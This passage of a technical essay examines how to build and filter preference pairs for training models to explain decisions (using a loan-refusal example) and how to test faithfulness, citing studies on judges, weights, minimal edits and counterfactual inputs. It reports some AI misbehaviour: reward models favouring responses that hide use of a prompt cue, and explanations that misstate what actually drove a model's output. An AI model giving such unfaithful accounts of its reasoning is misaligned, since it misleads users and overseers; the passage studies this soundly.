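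The model improved most on the criterion that separated the pairs least, so a large difference in the data doesn't guarantee a large improvement in the model. The labels may still have been right, since a small model can learn to stay on topic from a few hundred pairs but can hardly learn European banking law from them.

Before training, the researchers also corrupted some answers by swapping one law or article for another, or by inserting invented citations or claims. The paper gives two descriptions of which answers they corrupted. In one, they corrupted a copy of the preferred answer, which would make the error almost the only difference within the pair. In the other, they corrupted the answer that had already lost, which would make it worse but leave every other difference in place. This choice affects what a model learns from a pair more than the size of the pair's gap does.

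### Keeping only pairs without a trade-off

A developer can rule out preferring B to A by requiring dominance, which means the chosen explanation must score at least as high as the rejected one on every criterion and higher on at least one. This rule needs no weights, and it prevents a higher style score from making up for a lower faithfulness score.

Requiring one explanation to dominate the other discards many pairs. If four criteria are independent and never tie, the same explanation wins on all four in only one pair out of eight. If any two criteria correlate at 0.5 and the scores follow a bell curve, the share rises to 40%, but with 20 such criteria it falls below 10%. Ties help in practice, because one explanation can dominate another while tying with it on some criteria.

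Real datasets vary widely in how often objectives conflict. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (2025) found that helpfulness and harmlessness favoured different responses in more than half of the pairs in BeaverTails, a safety dataset. In HelpSteer, a general helpfulness dataset, more than 10% of pairs had a conflict, and the share rose as the researchers increased the number of objectives from three to five.

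Keeping only pairs on which two rewards agree also removes every example of a trade-off between them, as *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) points out. In the loan example, only C over A remains. The model would learn to write more plainly but would never see a faithful explanation preferred to a smoother, less faithful one.

Vu, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Objective-Conditioned Active Preference Learning for Multi-Objective Alignment*, measured the effect of excluding pairs on which the objectives conflict. They trained three models on three datasets with two, four and five objectives, with 1,800 labels available in each case. Their method chose the comparisons predicted to change the model most. When they excluded the conflicting pairs and used the same number of labels on other pairs, the average reward fell in all nine combinations of model and dataset.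 The fall was largest for two of the models on the dataset about helpfulness and harmlessness, and small elsewhere.

Without the ban, conflicts made up 29% to 80% of the pairs the method chose, depending on the dataset and the round of training. That is probably more than their share of all pairs. A model's judgments can't match both sides of a conflict, so the method tends to treat such pairs as informative.

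However, Vu and colleagues used a separate label for each objective instead of merging the objectives into one total, so one response could be "chosen" for helpfulness and "rejected" for harmlessness. They computed a separate DPO loss for each objective and combined the resulting updates. Their result therefore doesn't justify a single label preferring B to A, which would hide the conflict between faithfulness and clarity. It suggests keeping the pair and labelling it twice, with A chosen for faithfulness and B for clarity. The developer still has to decide how much weight to give each loss.

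Another option is to write a response that removes the conflict. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* looks for a new response that beats both members of a conflicting pair on every objective. For B and C, a close equivalent would be an explanation D with C's reasons and B's style, scoring 5 for faithfulness, 4 for completeness and 5 for both clarity and conciseness. D dominates B, and its 0.50 lead comes entirely from faithfulness.

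### Starting from the criterion

The methods so far collect explanations first and then look for usable pairs. *Criterion-Activated Preference Synthesis* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts with one criterion, such as "cite primary sources", and builds pairs in which that criterion should explain why one response is better.

A model writes prompts for which the criterion might matter, and models of several sizes then write 20 responses to each prompt. Two judges score every response from 1 to 10, using the median of three readings. The criterion judge scores how well the response meets the criterion, while the blind judge scores overall quality without seeing the criterion.

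Next comes the activation test, which checks whether the criterion matters for this prompt at all. It puts responses that score above 7 with the criterion judge in one group and those that score below 7 in another, and needs at least two in each. It then compares the groups' blind scores using Cohen's $d$, the difference between two averages in units of their typical spread:

$$d = \frac{\bar{b}_{+} - \bar{b}_{-}}{s_p}$$

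Here $\bar{b}_{+}$ and $\bar{b}_{-}$ are the average blind scores of the responses that meet the criterion and of those that fail it, and $s_p$ is the pooled standard deviation within the two groups. If three responses that meet the criterion have blind scores of 8, 8 and 7, and three that fail it have blind scores of 7, 6 and 8, the averages are 7.67 and 7, and $s_p$ and $d$ are both 0.82.

The prompt passes if $d$ is between 0.5 and 2. A lower value means that meeting the criterion hardly improves the response, as when the criterion is about citations and the prompt asks for a poem. A higher value often means that the difference is obvious. It can also result from coarse scoring, since scores of 7, 7, 7 against 6, 6, 6 make $d$ infinite.

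Even when the criterion matters for a prompt, two particular responses may differ mainly in something else. The attribution ratio is meant to catch this:

$$\text{AR} = \frac{\Delta_A}{\max(\Delta_A, \Delta_B) + \varepsilon}$$

$\Delta_A$ is the chosen response's lead with the criterion judge, $\Delta_B$ is its lead with the blind judge, and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If the chosen response leads by 2 on the criterion and by 5 overall, the ratio is 0.4, which suggests that something besides the criterion produced most of the overall lead. Wang and colleagues keep pairs with a ratio of at least 0.6.

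The chosen response must also have a blind score of at least 6 and a blind lead of 1 to 5 points. No response may appear in more than two pairs. The method ranks the remaining pairs by the ratio multiplied by the blind lead and keeps up to five for each prompt.

One of their legal pairs resembles the loan example. A painter's unregistered studio can't repay a loan, and the lender asks whether the painter must pay personally. Both responses correctly answer yes, but the rejected one relies on a rule about shareholders who abuse a company's limited liability, which doesn't apply because the studio was never a company. The criterion judge scored the two responses 9 and 5, and the blind judge scored them 9 and 7, so the ratio is 1. The pair teaches the model to give the right legal reason, and checking only the conclusion would miss the error in the rejected response.

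A ratio of 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, though, because it compares only the sizes of the two leads, not their causes. If the blind judge had given its two points entirely for length, the ratio would still be 1. Wang and colleagues use the ratio only to rank and filter pairs, not to estimate how much the criterion contributed to the preference.

### Results of the criterion-first method

The researchers trained Qwen3-8B with ordinary DPO on pairs chosen in different ways. They tested it on PLawBench, a benchmark of practical legal tasks in China, and IFBench, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions.

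| How they chose the pairs | PLawBench | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| No preference training | 41.29 | 25.67 |
| At random | 33.39 | 29.67 |
| Blind judge alone | 42.49 | 31.67 |
| Criterion judge alone | 44.10 | 31.00 |
| Full method | 47.89 | 35.00 |

The full method scored highest on both PLawBench and IFBench. When the researchers removed the attribution ratio and the activation test, the PLawBench score was still 46.21, so about three-quarters of the gain over the untrained model didn't depend on either check. One likely reason is that the legal criteria came from statutes and already suited the prompts. On IFBench, removing both checks lowered the score to 28.67, so they accounted for about two-thirds of the gain.

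Each score comes from a single training run, so differences of a point or less may be chance. Both judges were DeepSeek-V3.2 with different prompts, so any bias in that model affects both scores. Replacing the blind judge with three other models on 50 pairs changed the ranking of the pairs only moderately, but this check is too small to establish that the judges are independent. The method is also expensive, since producing about 2,000 medical pairs took 5.4 million judge calls and cost an estimated $1,600 to $1,900.

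None of the tests involved explaining a model's output, a task for which the requirement that overall quality also rise is a problem. Suppose a developer targets faithfulness and uses the equal-weight total in place of the blind score. C beats B by 2 points on faithfulness but ties it on the total, so the method would drop the pair. It also would not choose A over B, because A's total is lower.

Using a real blind judge may not help. If that judge has no record of what drove the lender's decision, it will probably rate B at least as highly as C, and faithfulness would then fail the activation test.

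A developer could give the blind judge the record without naming the criterion, or could drop the requirement about overall quality and limit the other differences instead. One such rule keeps a pair if the explanations differ by at least two points on faithfulness and by at most one on everything else, and labels the more faithful explanation "chosen". This rule keeps only one pair from A, B and C, with C chosen over B.

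### Changing one thing at a time

The surest way to limit the other differences is to make the second explanation by editing the first. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) used this method, called CLAIR, in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answered a prompt, and the stronger GPT-4 Turbo made small revisions to improve the answer. The revised answer became the chosen response and the original became the rejected one.

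They compared CLAIR with three other ways of making pairs from the same 32,000 prompts. Overlap is the number of distinct tokens (words or parts of words) that two responses share, divided by the number that appear in either. The other columns give the best change during DPO training, in percentage points, on two versions of MixEval-Hard, a benchmark of difficult questions with known answers.

| Pairs | Overlap | June 2024 version | August 2024 version |
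|---|---|---|---|
| CLAIR: an answer and its revision | 43% | +0.55 | +5.05 |
| Two answers from Llama, ranked by a judge | 39% | +4.00 | +5.20 |
| Two answers from other models, ranked by a judge | 18% | +1.10 | +4.30 |
| GPT-4 Turbo's own answer over Llama's | 24% | −5.00 | −3.10 |

(Wang and colleagues cite the 43% as the match between intended and actual attributions, but it measures only shared vocabulary.)

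The stronger model, GPT-4 Turbo, wrote the chosen response in both cases, but its revisions improved Llama while its fresh answers made it worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training uses any difference between the two responses to reduce the loss, even one unrelated to quality. A revision leaves fewer of these irrelevant differences.

With DPO, though, CLAIR's minimal edits did no better than a judge's choice between two of Llama's own answers. CLAIR did better only with a different training objective, which explicitly raises the probability of the chosen response and lowers that of the rejected one. With that objective, its best gain on the June version was 7.65 points. CLAIR's revisions also aimed to improve clarity, correctness and engagement together, so the two responses in a pair could still differ in several qualities.

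For the loan, a developer could edit B to give the debts as the main reason, without changing the style, to produce explanation D. The rejected response, B, then contains a mistake the model actually made. Adding an error to a good explanation is easier to automate, but the model may never make that error, in which case training it not to would help little.

An edit can also change more than the developer intended. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses minimal edits to decide whether a criterion belongs in a rubric, and gives an example in which the edit misleads. The task is to pick the prime number from a list, and the proposed criterion requires the answer to check the options in at least two separate steps. One answer shows how the other numbers factorise and then picks 29. Editing it to violate the criterion removes both steps and leaves only "Answer: (C)". A judge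 prefers the original because it gives a justification, not because it has two steps.

The remedy is to make a second pair in the opposite direction. A model writes the best answer it can while violating the criterion, such as "29 is the only option not divisible by 3", and then edits that answer to comply. In this example, the edit doesn't improve the answer, so the criterion is unnecessary. The method accepts a criterion only if meeting it improves the answer in both pairs. Across nine evaluation sets, rubrics built with both pairs identified the better response 79.2% of the time on average, compared with 76.1% for rubrics built with only the first kind of pair.

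The same problem can arise with explanations. Deleting the sentence about debts from C would make it less faithful, but also shorter and less complete. Replacing the debts with the time in the job would keep the length and structure. If some edits make explanations more faithful and others make them less faithful, the edited version is sometimes chosen and sometimes rejected, which prevents the model from learning to recognise edited text.

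### Matching length and style

When editing every pair is impractical, a developer can pair only explanations of similar length. This prevents the model from learning to write more or less from these pairs, and it doesn't require a judge.

But length and quality often go together for good reasons. In *JudgmentBench*, about 66% of human raters' advantage over chance when comparing responses was associated with length. *JudgmentBench* warns against calling all of this bias, because the better responses in its data tended to be longer. An explanation that covers four causes needs more words than one that covers two, so matching lengths removes many of the pairs that could teach completeness.

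Matching length also leaves other aspects of style uncontrolled, and an experiment in *Rubrics on Trial* shows how much these can matter. The experiment used RM-Bench, a collection of response pairs with a known winner. Each response comes in concise, detailed plain-text, and detailed formatted versions, the last with features such as headings and lists. The researchers always used the concise version of the better response and varied the style of the worse one. A judge then checked the responses against automatically written rubrics that weighted every criterion equally.

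Accuracy generally fell when the worse response became longer or gained formatting, even though the content and the correct answer stayed the same. The drop was sharpest for chat and safety questions. Rubrics that Yang and colleagues had tested with both kinds of edited pair still lost accuracy, but they were less sensitive to style than rubrics tested with one kind or written in a single attempt.

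The same paper gives an example of a rubric with one criterion for the correct answer and two for style. A response that names the wrong city in good style therefore beats a plain one that correctly names Canberra.

A developer can run a similar test on a sample of pairs by rewriting the losing explanation in the winner's style and scoring it again. Rewriting A in B's style gives D, which beats B by 4.75 to 4.25. The label reverses although the reasons haven't changed, so the original label must have come from the difference in style.

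### What each rule keeps

The table compares the rules on four loan pairs: B over A, C over A, C over B and D over B. For the attribution rule, faithfulness is the target, the equal-weight total stands in for the blind score, and the cutoffs are rescaled to scores from 1 to 5.

| Rule | What it protects against | What it loses | Loan pairs it keeps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gap of at least 0.5 | Labels that depend on small random errors | Ties that hide large, opposite differences | B over A, C over A, D over B |
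| Dominance | A gain on one criterion hiding a loss on another | Every example of a trade-off | C over A, D over B |
| Attribution | Overall leads much larger than the lead on the target | Pairs in which the target improves but the overall score doesn't | D over B |
| Limits on other differences | Large differences in style | Cases in which the faithful explanation reads much worse | C over B, D over B |
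| Minimal edits | Most unplanned differences | The variety of independently written explanations | D over B |
| Matched length | Length as a shortcut | Improvements that need more or fewer words | Any pair with similar lengths |

The pair D over B passes nearly every test, but someone had to write D. Editing also works best for isolated errors. If the model completely misunderstands a decision, correcting its explanation may mean rewriting most of the explanation.

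The rules address different problems, so a developer can combine them. A developer who wants to teach faithfulness would do better to start with limits on other differences and a batch of edited pairs than with a large score gap. Dominance is more suitable for teaching style, because preferring C over A shows how to write more plainly without being less faithful.

### Do unrelated differences cancel out?

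This filtering would be unnecessary if unrelated differences averaged out. The chosen explanation would then be clearer in some pairs and less clear in others, and over thousands of pairs the model would learn only the intended lesson.

This is correct when the unrelated difference is independent of the label. The random imbalance then shrinks relative to the size of the dataset. In 10,000 pairs where the longer explanation has an even chance of being chosen, the numbers of longer and shorter winners will typically differ by about 100, or 1% of the pairs. In a million pairs, they will typically differ by about 1,000, or 0.1%.

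Now suppose the judge mildly favors length, choosing the longer explanation 55% of the time. The longer explanation then wins 1,000 more pairs than the shorter one in a set of 10,000, and 100,000 more in a set of a million. The difference stays at 10% of the pairs however much data the developer collects, and more data only makes the training signal in favor of length more consistent.

Under equal weighting, the label depends on clarity and conciseness because they are part of the total that determines it. In the earlier example, where faithfulness correlated negatively with both, the clearer of two explanations gets the higher total about 74% of the time. The more faithful one gets it 50% of the time, so differences in faithfulness cancel out over many pairs.

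Evidence from real judges and raters supports this. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026), a study of clinical answers, found that preferred responses were systematically longer and that preference was negatively associated with scores on safety-critical criteria for both short and long case descriptions. Collecting more preferences of the same kind would not have removed this negative association.

The judges in *FinRegQA-EU* seem to have favored answers with more citations. Besides the DPO model, Rakhmasari and colleagues trained a model simply to imitate good answers. It cited about five sources per answer, compared with fewer than two for the DPO model, and its citation-quality score rose more than any other model's. But when a program checked the citations against those in the official answers, this model scored lowest, falling from 0.245 before training to 0.181. If judges reward the number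 of citations, answers with more of them will tend to be chosen in preference pairs whether or not the citations are right.

The source of the responses can also create an imbalance. Llama-3.3 wrote the chosen answer in 286 of the 359 pairs (80%), so any phrasing habit that distinguishes it from Apertus was mostly on the chosen side. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues created a more extreme imbalance when they always preferred GPT-4 Turbo's answer to Llama's. Every difference between the two models' styles then matched the label, and using 32,000 pairs didn't average these differences out. When both answers came from Llama, there was no reason for most such differences to favour one side, and training helped.

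Even independent differences may do harm in a dataset of ordinary size. Training on randomly chosen legal pairs lowered the PLawBench score by almost 8 points. Wang and colleagues suggest that random pairing often reversed the legally correct preference, but random labels should be wrong only about half the time, which would teach the model nothing on average. The model may also have learned accidental patterns in a limited set of pairs, though it is hard to tell from one training run.

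A developer can check for imbalance without training anything. For each criterion, and for features such as length, number of citations and source model, the developer counts how often the chosen explanation has more of it, leaving out ties. In $N$ independent pairs with no real association, the share should fall within about $1/\sqrt{N}$ of 50% 19 times out of 20. For 1,000 pairs, that is between 47% and 53%. If the chosen explanation is longer in 58%, the pairs favor longer explanations overall. For faithfulness, the share should be well above 50%. The developer should repeat the count for each type of case, because opposite imbalances among refusals and approvals can offset each other in the overall figure.

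Pairs can also be chosen so that the style differences cancel. Preferring C over B rewards faithfulness but also slightly worse style, because C scores one point lower on both clarity and conciseness. C scores one point higher than A on both, and the two are equal on faithfulness. With equal numbers of both kinds of pair, the style differences add up to zero, and C's two-point lead over B on faithfulness remains.

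## Testing the trained model one criterion at a time

Checking the pairs shows what the training data rewards, but the model may learn something else. In *FinRegQA-EU*, the small model improved most on the criterion that separated its pairs least. A developer therefore has to test the model too. The basic test is to have the model explain cases that were not in the training data, both before and after DPO, and compare the scores on each criterion.

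Suppose the lender's explanations change like this:

| Criterion | Before DPO | After DPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 4.2 | 3.8 | −0.4 |
| Completeness | 3.9 | 3.9 | 0 |
| Clarity | 3.7 | 4.3 | +0.6 |
| Conciseness | 3.6 | 4.2 | +0.6 |
| Equal-weight total | 3.85 | 4.05 | +0.2 |

A developer who watches only the total would conclude that training worked and might do more of it. The same four changes give different totals under other weights:

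| Weights | Change in total |
|---|---|
| Equal | +0.20 |
| The applicant's weights from earlier | +0.24 |
| 0.4 for faithfulness, 0.2 for each of the others | +0.08 |
| Clarity and conciseness merged into one style score | +0.07 |
| The auditor's weights from earlier | −0.10 |

The gain becomes a loss once faithfulness has more than half the weight and the other three criteria share the rest equally. Recomputing the total is easy, and a gain that changes sign under reasonable weights is a trade-off rather than an improvement.

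Each change also needs an uncertainty interval. The developer subtracts the earlier score from the later one for every case, then averages the differences. If their standard deviation is 1.2, the 95% interval for $n$ cases is roughly

$$\pm\, 1.96 \times \frac{1.2}{\sqrt{n}}$$

With 200 cases, the interval is ±0.17, so faithfulness fell by between 0.23 and 0.57. With 25 cases, it is ±0.47, and the fall could be due to chance. The interval accounts for random variation in which cases the developer tested, but not in the training run, so it is worth training several times with different random seeds.

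If the average score falls by 0.4, every explanation may have got slightly worse, or one in five may have dropped from 5 to 3. The second case is more serious because those applicants now get the wrong main reason. Evaluators can distinguish the two cases by checking the share of explanations that meet the minimum standard.

The judge that labelled the pairs shouldn't be the only one to score the results. If it scores confident wording as faithful, training will produce more confident wording and the judge will report a gain in faithfulness. A judge from another model family may make the same error, but is less likely to. This second judge should score the old and new explanations unlabelled and in random order.

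Length needs a separate check. If the new explanations are 40% shorter, they will probably score higher on conciseness whatever else has changed, and their clarity scores may rise for the same reason. The developer can compare only cases where the two versions are similar in length, or regress the change in score on the change in length and estimate the change at equal length. Both the adjusted and unadjusted figures are useful, since an applicant may benefit from a shorter text.

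### Changing the input

A second judge still has no access to what caused the decision. *Truthful or Fabricated?* (2025) describes how this affects training. A reward model gave higher rewards, on average, to responses that did not acknowledge using a cue in the prompt.

A developer can test faithfulness without asking any judge for a faithfulness score, by altering one entry in the application at a time, as in the loan example, and checking whether the explanation reports what changed the decision. If halving the applicant's debts turns the refusal into an approval, the debts influenced the decision and the explanation should give them as a reason. If five more years in the job leave the refusal in place, an explanation that blames the applicant's short time in the job is probably unfaithful. (One change can miss causes that matter only in combination, so several changes are better.)

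Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, use a measure of this kind called Phi-CCT. For each altered input, influence $I$ is 1 if the alteration changed the decision and 0 if it didn't. Mention $M$ is 1 if the explanation mentions the altered item and 0 if it doesn't. The measure is the correlation between the two over many inputs:

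$$\text{Phi-CCT} = \operatorname{Corr}(I, M)$$

Take 200 altered applications, half of which changed the decision. If the explanations mention the altered entry in 70 of the 100 influential cases and 20 of the others, the correlation is

$$\frac{70 \times 80 - 30 \times 20}{\sqrt{100 \times 100 \times 90 \times 110}} \approx 0.50$$

The numerator multiplies the counts of the two kinds of correct behaviour (mentioning what mattered and omitting what didn't) and subtracts the product of the counts of the two kinds of error. Mentioning the entry in 60 cases where it mattered and 60 where it didn't would give 0, so listing everything in the file doesn't raise the score.

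Cheah and colleagues turned the measure into a reward. They used reinforcement learning to train two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, to explain their own answers to reasoning questions. An explanation earned 1 if influence and mention agreed and 0 otherwise. The alteration was either a random word, such as an adverb before a verb, or a hint towards a wrong answer, such as "My teacher believes the answer is A". The table gives Phi-CCT on unseen questions from the datasets used in training and on questions from two other datasets:

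| Model and alteration | Before | After | Other datasets, before | Other datasets, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, random word | 0.048 | 0.536 | −0.073 | 0.070 |
| Qwen, random word | 0.210 | 0.404 | 0.069 | 0.093 |
| Llama, hint | 0.038 | 0.664 | 0.012 | 0.246 |
| Qwen, hint | 0.058 | 0.607 | 0.048 | 0.691 |

The 95% intervals are about ±0.03 to ±0.04 in the first two columns and up to ±0.07 in the others, so the gains on familiar datasets are clear. Cheah and colleagues describe the improvement on other datasets as consistent, but their figures support this only for hints. With random words, the correlation stayed below 0.1. (They also report that Llama, after training on random words, reached 0.178 on hints. Their detailed results give that figure for the reverse, training on hints and testing on random words.)

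The researchers separately used supervised fine-tuning to teach the models to answer yes or no when asked whether an alteration had changed their decision. The models got much better at this, but they still didn't mention the influence when they explained their answers.

The measure gives credit for naming the altered item, even if the explanation doesn't present it as a cause. In one case, inserting the word "tutorially" into an answer option made Llama switch to another option. Its explanation earned the full reward for saying that the person would not worry about being "organized in a tutorially fashion", with no sign that the word had changed the answer. In the loan example, "Your debts were not a concern" would likewise count as mentioning the debts. A developer should check whether the explanation gives the altered item as a reason. A language model can do this, since the explanation's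 text shows whether it does.

Training also made the explanations shorter, especially when they didn't mention the alteration. The researchers didn't measure whether readers found the explanations plausible or whether the models still answered well. They computed influence only once, from the models before training. As a model changes, an alteration that used to flip its answer may stop doing so, and some of the measured gain may come from that change. This problem doesn't arise if one model makes the lending decisions and another explains them, because training the explainer doesn't change the decisions. If one model does both, the developer has to repeat the alterations after training to recompute influence.

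Interventions can also supply the training preferences. *RewardExplainer* (2026) trains a model to explain why a reward model prefers one response to another, tests each proposed reason by intervention, and uses the results as preference feedback.

### Predicting what the model will do

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, start from a broader principle: a faithful explanation should help someone predict how the model will behave on similar cases. They showed a second model, the predictor, a question and the first model's answer, and asked it to predict the first model's answer to a slightly different question. The predictor did this once with the explanation and once without it. Their measure, normalised simulatability gain, is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation provides:

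$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

If a predictor is right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, the gain is 0.09/0.30, or 30%.

Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models, including versions of GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3, on 7,000 pairs of questions. Most came from tables of real data on topics such as heart disease, diabetes and income. The two questions in a pair usually differed in one or two facts. With five predictors, the average gain ranged from 11% to 37%, so every model's explanations contained useful information about its behaviour.

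But between about 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predictors got the answer wrong after reading them. In one case, Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white woman who had never married earned over $50,000, and it called her managerial job the dominant factor. When the researchers made her Black and divorced but kept her job the same, the prediction reversed. The explanation had mentioned neither race nor marital status, so a reader would have expected the prediction to stay the same. Because both changed at once, we can't tell from this example which of them mattered.

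A predictive explanation isn't necessarily faithful. When the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different model that had given the same answer, most of the gain in prediction remained. For the GPT-5 family, it fell from 35.9% to 31.7%. A borrowed explanation can't be based on what happened inside the model being predicted, so much of the gain must come from plausible reasons that happen to fit. The advantage of a model's own explanation, 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points depending on the family, is better evidence of faithfulness. A developer who uses this test before and after DPO should include borrowed explanations for comparison.

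The same study measured how the gain changed during the training of Olmo 3, a family of open models with published checkpoints from each stage. The gain was flat or fell during pretraining, when a model learns to predict text. It then rose through the later stages of supervised fine-tuning, DPO and reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The largest model that reasons at length before answering reached 34.3% at its final checkpoint. The exception was fine-tuning on a dataset for ordinary assistants, without long reasoning, which lowered the gain.

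The Olmo results count against the idea that preference training always makes explanations less faithful. They provide little evidence about pairs made from averaged scores, because Olmo's DPO data was general-purpose, the training stages came in a fixed order, and there were no alternative labels for comparison.

### Explanations that people use to make decisions

A model may also predict well from an explanation that doesn't help people. Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, measured the effect on people directly. Participants read a short social-media post and decided whether a person or an AI had written it. Each post came with an explanation that listed two to six features to look for, without a verdict.

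The researchers collected 21,263 decisions from 2,452 people who read explanations written by three leading models. People were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than guessing. The researchers then trained a simulator on these decisions to estimate how likely people were to answer correctly after reading a given explanation. They used its estimates as the reward for training Qwen 3.6 to write better explanations.

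One of the baselines was close to the procedure in the loan example. Qwen 3.6, acting as the judge, chose the better of two explanations for each post, and the researchers trained another copy of Qwen 3.6 on those choices with DPO. They then randomly assigned 693 people to explanations from one of four trained models. The table gives estimated accuracy, adjusted for differences between participants and between posts:

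| What training rewarded | All posts | Human-written | AI-written |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions, predicted from people's decisions | 63.7% | 66.6% | 60.7% |
| Correct decisions, predicted from a model's simulated decisions | 55.1% | 61.8% | 48.2% |
| The model's own correct verdict | 54.6% | 61.0% | 48.1% |
| A judge's choices (DPO) | 51.0% | 57.6% | 44.3% |

The 95% interval for the DPO model is 47.5% to 54.5%, so its explanations may not have helped. The experiment had no group with explanations from the untrained Qwen, so it can't show whether DPO made the explanations worse. The judge may not account for the whole 12.7-point gap between the first and last rows, because those two models also differed in training method. The first two rows, which differ by 8.6 points, are a cleaner comparison because their methods were the same except that one used people's decisions and the other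 used a model's imitation of them.

The judge's choices may partly explain the poor result. For AI-written posts, 83.6% of the explanations the judge chose focused on features associated with human writing, such as informal wording or mistakes. In the first round of data collection, people were right about AI-written posts 37.3% of the time when the explanation focused on such features, and 65.3% of the time when it focused on features associated with AI writing.

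That contrast is observational. A post with obvious signs of AI is more likely to get an explanation that points them out, and is also easier to identify without help. The candidate explanations may already have favoured human features, since only 52.8% of those for AI-written posts used words associated with AI text. Some of the 83.6% may therefore come from the models that wrote the explanations rather than from the judge.

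The study also doesn't test equal weighting. The judge's prompt listed five criteria (clarity, relevance, usefulness, distinctiveness and coverage), but the judge had to make a single overall choice, so there were no scores to average. The study does offer a good outcome to measure. For the loan, a developer could show people an explanation, change one entry in the application and ask them to predict the new decision.

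### Two equal weights in educational explanations

Bao, Denny and colleagues (2026), in *RLearner-LLM*, did use equal weights to build explanation pairs. Their models explain the answers to multiple-choice questions in biology, medicine and law. For each question, the model wrote several explanations, and two other models scored them. One estimated the probability that the explanation logically implies the correct option, which the researchers call the entailment score. The other, the verifier, rated quality from 1 to 5 and was meant to protect fluency. The first version of the total score was

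$$H = 0.5 \times \text{entailment} + 0.5 \times \frac{\text{quality} - 1}{4}$$

The researchers formed a pair whenever two totals differed by at least 0.05. They used this version for LLaMA-2-13B, which changed as follows after DPO. Every measure is on a scale from 0 to 1, and answer coverage is how much of the correct option's wording appears in the explanation:

| Questions | Entailment | Quality | Total | Answer coverage |
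|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiff biology | +0.265 | −0.031 | +0.117 | −0.019 |
| Sydney biology | +0.303 | −0.089 | +0.107 | +0.008 |
| Auckland law | +0.053 | −0.032 | +0.011 | +0.003 |
| UK medicine, year 1 | +0.339 | −0.060 | +0.139 | +0.021 |
| UK medicine, year 2 | +0.157 | +0.026 | +0.091 | +0.165 |

The total rose on all five sets of questions, but quality fell on four. The falls were small, at most 0.36 points on the original 5-point scale, and without published intervals, some could be noise. Still, the invented loan results show the same pattern, and the total alone would not have shown it.

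Chosen explanations had entailment scores 17 to 18 times as high as rejected ones, but the two groups' quality ratings were indistinguishable. Entailment therefore decided most labels, even though the two scores were weighted equally. Bao and colleagues state that every chosen explanation beat its partner on both scores, but ranking explanations by the sum of the scores can't ensure this.

The same formula had the opposite effect on another model. When the researchers used it to train Qwen3-8B, entailment fell by 0.089 in law and 0.035 in first-year medicine, while quality rose by 0.168 and 0.123. The total rose in both subjects. A developer can't tell from the weights alone which criterion's score will fall.

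A second version multiplied the two scores, subtracted a penalty for length and required chosen explanations to have answer coverage of at least 0.5. After training on pairs built this way, Gemma 4 E4B improved its entailment on four of the five sets, but its answer coverage fell on four despite this minimum.

Shorter explanations may account for much of the apparent gain in logic, since an entailment model may detect the answer more easily in a short text. On Cardiff biology, LLaMA-2 took 19.9 seconds per question before DPO and 5.9 seconds after it, so the new explanations were probably much shorter. An earlier DPO model, whose labels were based on the verifier alone and did not reward entailment, had already raised entailment from 0.056 to 0.291, nearly nine-tenths of the later model's gain. The same entailment model also scored both the training pairs and the final results, a circularity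 that the researchers acknowledge.

They also report that GPT-4o-mini, as a judge, preferred the original LLaMA-2 explanations to those of a verifier-trained model in 69% of comparisons. They plausibly blame a bias towards long texts, but they didn't compare explanations of equal length. The claim that the judge chose the worse explanations is based mainly on the entailment score.

### The missing experiment

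These studies are stronger evidence about judges than about weights. Shu and colleagues show that training on a judge's choices can produce explanations that hardly help people, but their judge used no weights. Bao and colleagues show that a total score can rise while one of its equally weighted parts falls, but they don't show that other weights would have prevented this.

The closest comparison is for Qwen3-8B on Cardiff biology. The entailment score was 0.196 before DPO. After DPO, it was 0.142 with labels based on entailment alone, 0.137 with labels based on quality alone, and 0.139 or 0.141 with equal weights, depending on the pool of questions. The weights apparently made almost no difference to entailment, but this is one measure on 100 test questions, and the runs may have differed in other ways, such as the number of pairs. The comparison of the sum with the product doesn't isolate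 the effect of the weights either, because the length penalty and the minimum standard also changed. The product's weights of 0.7 and 0.3 could hardly matter, since multiplying by them only scales every product by 0.21.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, ran a better-controlled experiment on general writing. They trained Mistral-7B with reinforcement learning and kept the prompts, the judge and the equal weights fixed. The only change was what they did to each criterion score before averaging. They trained each version with three random seeds and tested it on WritingBench, a benchmark scored from 10 to 100:

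| What the researchers averaged | Score |
|---|---|
| No training | 43.3 |
| Raw scores | 45.8 ± 0.4 |
| Scores converted to probabilities | 48.5 ± 0.4 |
| Scores with extreme values capped | 52.2 ± 0.3 |

Capping limits how much any one criterion can add to the difference between two responses. The results show that how a developer combines scores can greatly affect the trained model, even when nothing else changes.

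Fan and colleagues also compared weights, but only by how well they ranked existing responses. A benchmark's official importance weights improved the ranking in four of ten settings, made it worse in four and left two unchanged. However, the correct ranking came from counting how many criteria each response satisfied, which favours equal weights because it treats every criterion as equally important.

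Yang and colleagues compared importance weights with equal ones in their reinforcement-learning runs, but on general responses rather than explanations. No published study appears to have trained models on explanation pairs while changing only the weights.

Such an experiment would be fairly cheap, because the costly steps happen once. A model writes several explanations of each case, and a judge with a record of altered inputs scores them on every criterion. The researchers then fix a set of pairs and label it in several ways:

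| Version | Labels |
|---|---|
| Equal | 0.25 for each criterion |
| Moderate | 0.5 for faithfulness, the rest shared equally |
| High | 0.7 for faithfulness, the rest shared equally |
| Minimum standard | Explanations below 4 for faithfulness lose to those at 4 or above; equal weights decide the rest |
| Random reversals | Equal weights, with as many labels reversed at random as differ between Equal and Moderate |

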